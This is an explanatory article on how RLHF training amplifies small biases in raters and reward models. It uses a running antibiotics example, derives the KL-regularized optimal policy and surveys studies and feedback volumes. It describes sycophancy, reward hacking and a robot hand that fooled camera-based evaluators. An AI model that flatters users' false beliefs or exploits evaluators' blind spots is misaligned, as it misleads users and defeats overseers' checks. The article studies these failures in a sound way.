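# How gradient-based training finds the blind spots of its evaluators

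## How do ratings change a model's behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then adjusts the model so that its answers score well with that network. The present form of the method dates from 2017, when researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. It became the usual way to turn a text predictor into an assistant after OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

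This kind of training moves a model towards whatever its evaluators score highly. An evaluator can be a paid rater, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, the network that predicts ratings, or an automatic check such as a suite of tests for a computer program. Evaluators make some mistakes repeatedly. If an evaluator regularly overrates some kind of answer, training can make the model give more answers of that kind, even if no one has noticed the mistake.

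Developers have added many other training signals since 2022, but they still collect human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra lists the grading of answers during reinforcement learning among the places where OpenAI improved the model's alignment.

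### A model as a set of probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so any exact wording is very improbable, and it makes more sense to consider the total probability of all answers of a particular kind.

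Suppose a user writes that they have had a cold for three days and asks which antibiotic will clear it up. The user is mistaken, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Most answers a model might give either go along with the mistake and name a drug, or correct it. Suppose the model has a 30% probability of agreeing and a 70% probability of correcting the user. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over answers is called the model's policy, written π(y | x) for answer y and prompt x. Changing the model's behaviour means shifting these probabilities.

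Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measure it as the average probability of agreement over prompts that convey a false belief. Their definition excludes plain ignorance, such as when a model gets the facts about antibiotics wrong though nobody has suggested an answer. Sycophancy is a convenient test case because there are only two outcomes to track, the right one is known, and it's easy to see how a rater might pick the wrong one.

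### One prompt through the pipeline

Before RLHF begins, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on answers written by people, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing them. Writing these answers is expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, particularly for qualities like tone and politeness that have no single correct form. Developers therefore move on to comparisons. They also keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, for later use.

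The model samples two answers to the question about the cold. Answer A suggests amoxicillin and wishes the user a quick recovery. Answer B explains that antibiotics do nothing for a cold and recommends rest. A rater reads both and picks one. The choice doesn't record the rater's reasons or how much better the chosen answer was. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt.

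Developers then fit a reward model to a large collection of such choices. Typically they take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

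The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible. If raters preferred the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is about 0.4 in its favour. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave every prediction the same, because predictions depend only on differences.

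Now the raters drop out. The model answers a fresh set of prompts with no human labels attached, and the reward model scores each answer. OpenAI, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the loop plainly: present a prompt, have the model write responses, rate them, and update the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less. The update does this by changing the probabilities of the tokens in the sampled answers. The quantity that training tries to maximize is

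$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's answers. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model: it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. It equals zero if nothing has changed. The weight β sets the price of moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. (Notation varies. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight, and in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimization.)

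If we treat each kind of answer as a single answer and agreement scores 0.4 more than correction, a policy that moves from 30% agreement to 60% raises its expected reward by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. With β = 1, the KL penalty is larger than the gain in reward, so the move lowers the training objective. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.019, so the objective rises even though the rate of bad medical advice doubles.

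Developers accept this trade-off because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsensical text. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

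Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, raises the probability of answers that score better than expected and limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

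### Blind spots and ordinary mistakes

Raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates from three projects that range from 63% to 77%. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences in taste and some from carelessness, which is less dangerous than it seems.

Suppose attentive raters would choose the correcting answer 80% of the time, but each rater presses the wrong button at random on one comparison in ten. The correcting answer then wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The fitted score difference shrinks from 1.4 to about 1.0 but still favours the correcting answer. Random slips pull results towards 50:50 and never past it, and because they don't favour any kind of answer, they tend to average out as comparisons accumulate. With few comparisons, a reward model can still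 fit the noise.

A blind spot is a kind of output that an evaluator regularly scores higher than it deserves. If many raters believe that antibiotics cure colds, their errors all favour that claim, and responses that agree with it may win 60% of comparisons. Collecting more ratings from the same people would measure that 60% more precisely without correcting the error.

Raters with a blind spot may still prefer the better answer. For example, well-informed judges might choose the correction 90% of the time, while the actual raters choose it 60% of the time. The raters then badly overrate agreement (the score difference should be 2.2 and is 0.4), but training on this prompt still favours the correction. Training favours the bad answer when raters overrate agreement enough to reverse the order, or when the bad answer gains enough points for something else, such as a friendlier tone, to overtake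 the correction.

Evidence from InstructGPT suggests that reward models learn mostly what raters have in common. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 70% of the choices of raters in the group left out. The small difference suggests that the quirks of individual raters had little effect, but this test would not detect a mistake that most raters make.

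Training on ratings can then lead to reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that don't serve the purpose the score was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues distinguish the true utility of an answer from its learned reward, and say that optimization hacks the reward when it drives the policy to answers with high learned reward but without correspondingly high utility. A reward model can be accurate on average over the answers that raters compared and still fail in this way, because optimization concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates. This blind spot is a property of the evaluator, and it can remain harmless if no policy ever produces those answers.

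### Where the flaw sits

The same bad answer about antibiotics can get a high score for different reasons, and the fix depends on the reason.

The flaw may lie in human judgement. A rater may share the misconception, or may know better and still prefer the answer that feels more supportive. Haste also contributes, and Casper and colleagues point out that platforms often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners. But the same paper cites an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Users can be poor evaluators too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI initially judged that several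 changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

The reward model may also learn the wrong thing from raters who judge perfectly well. If the correct answers they preferred also happened to sound confident, the reward model can learn to reward confidence. A confident recommendation of amoxicillin then scores well, even though no rater ever approved one.

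For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly let software decide whether an answer is right, without raters or a learned score. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting reward as often 0 or 1. An automatic check goes wrong when it tests something narrower than its designers wanted. A program that stores the expected outputs of a known set of tests will pass them without solving the problem. A crude check on medical answers might look for the name of a drug whenever a user asks which drug to take, and a bad answer that names one would pass. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in this setting as a failure of specification, because a correct checker would have scored good and bad answers differently. By contrast, they attribute a bias in a reward model fitted to human preferences to the preferences themselves.

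Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a hint from the user towards a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. When they scored the answers with publicly available reward models, the correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40%. The experimenters had instructed the model to agree or to correct, so its answers may differ from those it would give without that instruction. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone whether raters liked agreement or the reward models learned to favour it by accident.

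### Search without intent

Training can find and exploit an evaluator's blind spots without the model intending to. It searches by sampling answers, scoring them, and reinforcing the ones that score well. The simplest version of this search, best-of-N sampling, leaves out reinforcement. Software draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues call this a Monte Carlo search, meaning a search by random draws, and warn that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, whereas training reinforces high-scoring answers, so each round samples from a policy that the previous round has shifted toward them.

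A policy can be as simple as a two-row table that lists "agree" at 30% and "correct" at 70%. Training repeatedly draws a row at random according to these percentages, and raises the row's percentage whenever it scores above average. If agreeing scores higher than correcting, the percentage for "agree" gradually rises, even though a table has no wish to flatter.

Casper and colleagues describe a physical example. Experimenters trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it *looked* like it was grasping the object. The evaluators couldn't tell the difference from that angle, so they approved the movement. A language model may well be able to represent its evaluators and what they like, which could make the problem worse, but the basic mechanism doesn't require that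 ability.

Other ways of producing answers for an audience also involve trial, judgement and repetition. The argument that this kind of training is an especially thorough search for evaluators' mistakes rests on five properties, each of them a claim that evidence could overturn:

1. Training uses so many scored answers that even a slight lean in the evaluators' judgement adds up to a steady push.
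2. Every score goes straight back to the answer that earned it, so whatever raised the score becomes more common even if nobody knows what it was.
3. Because the policy draws its answers at random, it keeps producing variants that no one planned, and some of them land on a blind spot.
4. The optimizer has no norms and no shame, so it reinforces an undeserved high score exactly as it reinforces a deserved one.
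5. The reward model extends raters' quirks to answers no one has rated, which can spread a few human mistakes over a great many outputs.

A training method can have some of these properties without the others. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to PPO, adjusts the policy on a fixed set of human comparisons. In its basic form it samples no new answers during training, so it does no random exploration. It also has no separate reward model, although Liu and colleagues show that the policy's probabilities, relative to those of the reference model, act as an implicit one.

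## How does a slight lean in the ratings become a large change in behaviour?

A policy can raise its training objective by agreeing more often with the user's mistake about antibiotics, even after the KL penalty is subtracted. Training keeps shifting the policy in that direction until the extra reward no longer exceeds the extra penalty. An exact formula gives this stopping point, which can differ greatly from the raters' own preferences.

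If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, a milder lean than before, the score gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. A lean of that size is realistic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and estimated how much each of 23 features of an answer affected the rater's choice. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features.

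### Where the reward stops paying for the penalty

Call the reference model's probability of agreement q, the trained policy's probability p and the score gap d. If we again treat each kind of answer as a single answer, the training objective is, apart from a constant,

$$p\,d \;-\; \beta\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,\right]$$

The objective peaks where its slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

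$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{\,d/\beta}$$

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of agreement. Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(d/β). The reference model agrees 30% of the time, so its odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With β = 0.1, a gap of d = 0.2 gives an exponent of 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The new odds are 3.2, so the policy agrees 76% of the time. With β = 0.05, the exponent is 4, the multiplier is about 55, and the policy agrees 96% of the time.

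At β = 0.1, moving from 76% to 96% would add 0.04 to the expected reward but about 0.055 to the penalty, so the move would lower the objective.

The same reasoning works for any number of answers. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, an answer's reward minus β times the logarithm of π/π_ref must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability towards the first would raise the objective.

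A slight lean in the ratings becomes a large change in behaviour because the formula divides the score gap by β, which is usually small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. It also shows that, with two answers, the optimal policy gives each one a probability proportional to its reference probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer it. When β is 0.1 and the two answers started out equally likely, a 55 to 45 split among raters becomes odds of 55¹⁰ to 45¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1. With the same β and starting point, if 80% of raters prefer one answer, the policy gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

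The table shows the optimal rate of agreement for a reference model that agrees 30% of the time.

| Comparisons won by agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% | under 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 53% | 33% | 59% | 83% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% | 96% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% | 99.9% |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one way a figure like 53% could arise. In their example, raters would normally split evenly, but a fifth of the ratings come from people under stress, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. Overall preference for that kind of answer rises by only 3 points, to 53%, and the score gap by 0.12, but at β = 0.1 the model's odds of giving such an answer more than triple. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system.

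The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score is equivalent to halving β. Two developers who both set β to 0.05 may therefore be optimizing at quite different strengths.

### When answers of one kind get different scores

Real agreeing answers are not all alike. Some are polished and some are crude, and the reward model scores them differently. Shapira and colleagues extend the result to this case. Let g equal 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as agreement with a false belief, and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy changes the rate of the behaviour by

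$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

Each answer has a weight of exp(r/β), and Z is the average weight. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behaviour have larger weights on average than the rest. In the running example, an agreeing answer has a weight of 7.4 and a correcting answer has a weight of 1. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.4 − 1) / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7), or 0.46, which is the rise from 30% to 76%.

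The factor 0.3 × 0.7 measures how much the reference model's answers vary. If the model always corrects the user, or always agrees, the factor is zero and its behaviour doesn't change, whatever the scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives the same result for two answers, showing that a reference probability of 0 or 1 does not change. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that stays confident of the facts whatever the user believes will hardly drift in this way.

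The final rate of agreement depends on how often the reference model already agrees. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the trained model would agree 7% of the time at β = 0.1 and 36% at β = 0.05, provided that training samples the rare agreeing answers at all.

When optimization is weak, the exponential is close to a straight line, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones and falls if they score lower. The change is roughly q(1 − q) times the gap in average scores, divided by β. At β = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 4.2 percentage points in the running example, and the exact figure is 4.4. At β = 0.05, it gives a rise of 84 points, which is impossible when agreement starts at 30%.

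Under strong optimization, even the predicted direction can be wrong, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which a few rare answers reverse the outcome. In a version with the roles switched, every correcting answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 3. Correcting answers score far higher on average, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At β = 0.5 it rises back to 23%. At β = 0.1 the policy agrees nearly all the time, almost always with the rare answer that scores 3. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would miss the reversal.

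### Which comparisons create the gap

The scores come from ratings, so it should be possible to spot a dangerous lean in the ratings themselves. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, don't directly tell us which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. For each pair they take the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average:

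$$B(x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If some set of scores can reproduce all the raters' preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model has learned those scores perfectly, B equals the gap in average scores. A positive B then means that weak optimization increases agreement. B is specific to a prompt, so it can be positive for users on both sides of the same argument. If it is, the raters favour agreement whatever the user's opinion.

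B differs from the share of comparisons that agreement wins. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are polished and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed comparisons, yet B is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09) because the crude answers lose so heavily. Agreement would fall, as the negative average suggests, only under extremely weak optimization. At β = 0.1, the policy would drop the crude answers and keep the polished ones, raising agreement from 30% to 96%.

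Human preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula either. People may prefer one answer to a second, and the second to a third, but not prefer the first to the third by as much as the formula implies. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B favours agreement but the best-fitting scores favour correction. They also prove that B has the right sign as long as it is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

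Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that B is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because a mistaken user is then judging their own mistake.

### Evidence from reward models and ratings

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models have the gap that the theory requires by comparing the scores they gave to agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar for three public reward models, the largest nearly 20 times the size of the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

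They then used this tilt to predict how best-of-N would change the answers of a different model, which had no instruction to agree or to correct. They sorted the prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second.

Best-of-N has a similar formula, which multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and a middling one is almost never chosen. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny advantage in score has the same effect as a huge one if it puts an answer on top.

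The experiment is a fair test of whether a lean measured on one model's artificial answers carries over to another model's natural ones, but a weaker test of training. The same reward model did both the sorting and the selecting, so we should expect some agreement between them. The instructed answers may also have differed in style, for example in how encouraging they sounded, and the experiment didn't control for length or sentiment. The second model did agree with users' errors more often after PPO training than before, but this result comes from a single pair of models.

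Human ratings don't lean as uniformly as those in the running example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of cases and less in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally.

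Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59%, 59% and 52% of the time. Much of this preference was justified, because the user was often right. But on moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, raters in Chatbot Arena still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment disfavoured it by 2.3 points. A lean of 55% towards false beliefs is therefore plausible for some prompts and some groups of raters, but we shouldn't assume it everywhere.

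### The same mechanism amplifies good judgement

The formula applies to raters' correct preferences as well as their mistakes. In the table's first row, raters prefer the correction in 55% of comparisons, and agreement falls from 30% to 5% at β = 0.1. If raters are evenly split, agreement doesn't change at any β. Optimization only enlarges differences already in the scores, but a reward model trained on limited data can introduce differences that its raters never expressed.

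This amplification is a large part of why RLHF works with mediocre ratings. Slocum and colleagues mainly object to it because it wipes out minority views where people legitimately differ. But they point out that where disagreement is random error, overweighting the majority makes the result more accurate, much as a majority vote does. Raters who are right 55% of the time can train a policy that is right far more often.

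In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found an even starker version of this in GRPO with an unreliable pass/fail checker. Their index J is the share of correct answers that the checker passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. In their basic model, which has no KL penalty, correct answers eventually take over if J is positive, and wrong ones if J is negative. The size of J mainly affects how fast this happens. With enough training, a checker that passes 70% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones would produce a policy that writes correct programs. If the two percentages were swapped, the policy would learn to write wrong programs instead. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and added errors to the checking, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

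Real scorers have several leans at once, some good and some bad. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement. The researchers then optimized against the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Best-of-N selection made answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, whereas reinforcement learning made them more likely to. This is consistent with the theory, because the covariance depends on the starting model as well as the scores, and the two experiments started from different models.

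In another test, researchers drew 4,096 answers per question from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers the preference model picked were sycophantic. With a perfect scorer, which always prefers a truthful answer, the figure was about 25%. Most of the difference is due to the preference model's errors. The remaining 25% presumably come from questions where none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

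### How closely real training follows the formula

The formula describes a policy that can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately and has trained until it can't improve further. Shapira and colleagues also assume a reward model with unlimited data. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, and developers can stop training well short of the optimum. In that case, training moves the rate towards 76% but may never reach it.

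Falling short of the optimum can be less safe than reaching it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small, the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Training then tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, which are easy for a network to learn.

The most direct evidence from training shows a small effect growing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using another language model as the evaluator. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and wrote two scoring guides for each, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. None of the guides mentioned sycophancy, though some came close. The guide for social harmony, for example, favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong.

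After 10 training steps, the models whose guides rewarded the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped. At 1,000 steps, it was positive for all 20 values. For 20 values chosen at random, some differences were positive and others negative. Three points is far less than the jumps in the table, but the guides' scores are on a different scale, so the two can't be compared directly.

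## How much feedback does training use, and what does the volume make detectable?

A slight bias in raters' judgement can grow into a large change in behaviour only if the reward model learns it, which is more likely with more ratings. The phrase "millions of judgements" can refer to the comparisons that raters make, the scores that the reward model computes during training, or the feedback, such as a thumbs-up, that users give a deployed model. Comparisons and user feedback contain new information about what people like, whereas the scores only apply what the reward model has already learned.

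### Three different counts

OpenAI's early experiments used far more reward model scores than human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) trained GPT-2 to summarize text using 60,000 human choices, each picking the best of four summaries. The policy produced 2 million summaries for the reward model to score, about 33 for every human choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used 64,832 human comparisons and 1 million scored summaries.

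The amount of feedback used to train InstructGPT depends on what we count as one judgement. The contractors ranked answers to 33,207 training prompts. Each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues then scored 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat models and used 2,919,326 in total, including public datasets. More than a million of the public comparisons come from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Training with PPO ran for 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers, so the reward models scored at most about 205,000 answers in that stage, far fewer than the number of comparisons they were trained on. In an earlier stage, Meta also sampled several answers per prompt, scored them, and trained the model on the best one.

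More recent figures are less complete. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on a million messages from Meta AI's chatbot, labelled by whether the user had added a heart emoji (a "Love reaction"). Its training run scored roughly 5 million answers, over about 10,000 steps with a batch of 128 and four candidate answers per item. *RightDiff* (2026) pools four public sources into about 109,000 pairs, some of which come from programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The largest live signal comes from the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the editor's Tab model, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day.

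| Quantity | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Ziegler and colleagues | 60,000 choices among four |
| Human comparisons | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 pairs |
| Human comparisons | Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 rankings (0.2–1.2 million pairs) |
| Human comparisons | *Llama 2* | 1.4 million pairs (2.9 million with public data) |
| Human and constructed comparisons | *RightDiff* | about 109,000 pairs |
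| Reward-model scores | Ziegler and colleagues | 2 million |
| Reward-model scores | Stiennon and colleagues | 1 million |
| Reward-model scores | Ouyang and colleagues | 256,000 |
| Reward-model scores | *Llama 2* | 100,000–200,000 with PPO |
| Reward-model scores | Han and colleagues | about 5 million |
| Live signals | Han and colleagues | 1 million labelled messages |
| Live signals | Jackson and colleagues | over 400 million requests a day |

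Llama 2 is the only one of these projects that used millions of human comparisons, and it reaches that number only if public data is included. Some projects used millions of reward-model scores, while others used far fewer. Live products can collect more than a million feedback signals within minutes. Developers of today's leading chatbots generally confirm in public documents that they use human preferences, but do not disclose how many.

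### What a given number of comparisons can detect

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in one feature, such as a friendly closing line, and choose the answer with that feature 51% of the time. Could this be chance? With n comparisons and indifferent raters, the observed share will fall within a certain margin of 50% in 95% of samples:

$$\text{margin} \;=\; 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} \;\approx\; \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

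A margin of one percentage point requires n = 9,604. With a million comparisons, the margin is about 0.1 points.

Even with 9,604 comparisons, a true lean of 51% would pass this test only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below 51% as above it. Detecting the lean in 80% of samples takes about twice as many comparisons. The last column of the table shows how long a writer who receives 20 such judgements a week would need to reach the smaller number.

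| True share | Comparisons for a margin that size | For an 80% chance of detection | Writer with 20 judgements a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 190 | 5 weeks |
| 55% | 384 | 780 | 4 months |
| 53% | 1,067 | 2,200 | 1 year |
| 51% | 9,604 | 19,600 | 9 years |
| 50.1% | 960,400 | 2 million | 920 years |

A 51% lean is large enough to matter, because its score gap of 0.04 would raise agreement from 30% to 39% at β = 0.1 and to 49% at β = 0.05. A lean of 50.1% would raise it only to about 32%, even at β = 0.05. So for any single feature, the first ten or twenty thousand comparisons matter much more than the next million, unless optimization is extremely strong. Tiny leans can still add up if the scores are additive. An answer with 20 features that each win 50.1% of comparisons would then gain 0.08, twice as much as an answer with one feature that wins 51%.

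The reward model can fit leans that exist only by chance, because its training doesn't include a significance test. If raters don't care about some feature and only 1,000 comparisons vary in it, about one sample in 17 will show a lean of three points or more in either direction. Training can exploit that lean too. A lean that passes the 95% threshold probably reflects the raters' preferences, but training may respond to leans well below it.

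Real answer pairs rarely differ in only one feature, and many don't differ in the one being studied. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how often a feature is relevant to the choice between two answers. Extra bold and italic text is relevant in 60% of pairs from arena websites, where users vote on answers, but in only 2% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset focused on value-laden topics. At these rates, collecting 9,604 pairs where this feature is relevant would take about 16,000 arena pairs or 480,000 PRISM pairs.

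Features also tend to occur together. If friendly answers are usually longer, it's hard to tell from the ratings which of the two qualities raters like. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, separating their effects takes about five times as much data, or 50,000 comparisons for a one-point lean. Developers can remove some features from the comparison, but only those that someone has thought to list. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta filtered pairs by their difference in length and number of emoji so that its preference model wouldn't rely on either.

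The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues found such pairs so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. If we count each InstructGPT ranking as one judgement, the margin is 0.54 points. It shrinks to 0.09 points if we count up to 36 independent pairs per ranking, but that figure is surely too optimistic.

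Having few raters also limits how well the data can represent people in general. If individual raters' shares differ with a standard deviation of five points, the average of 40 raters estimates the average for people in general only to within about 1.5 points, however many comparisons each rater makes. But training responds to the people who did the rating, so the model can learn a preference peculiar to those 40.

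### What more data corrects

A large volume of feedback lets training detect evaluators' slight preference for better answers as well as their slight biases, and it helps average out careless mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. Where they had three labels, the majority choice matched the researchers' own judgement 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labels. If labelers and researchers all made mistakes independently, at the rates their disagreements imply, the majority choice would match about 78% of the time. Most of the errors therefore look random, although a mistake that labelers and researchers shared would count as agreement in these figures.

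More comparisons also improved the reward model, though slowly. In the same project, each doubling of the data raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model added 1.8. At that rate, a gain of five points would take about 23 times as much data. For Llama 2, accuracy was still rising after Meta had used all its comparisons. Accuracy here means how well the reward model predicts what raters will choose. If raters overrate flattery, a reward model that learns to overrate it too becomes more accurate by this measure.

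In the 2019 experiments, a habit among the labelers may have persisted through 60,000 judgements. The summarization models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copying as a quick check on accuracy, a habit that more labels of the same kind would not have corrected. Labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. But when choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% with each other.

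Extra reward-model scores can't fix this either. The reward model is fixed once fitted, so scoring another million answers yields no new information about the raters. It gives the policy more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates, including kinds that no one has rated. Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training policies against one reward model with a range of KL penalties and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

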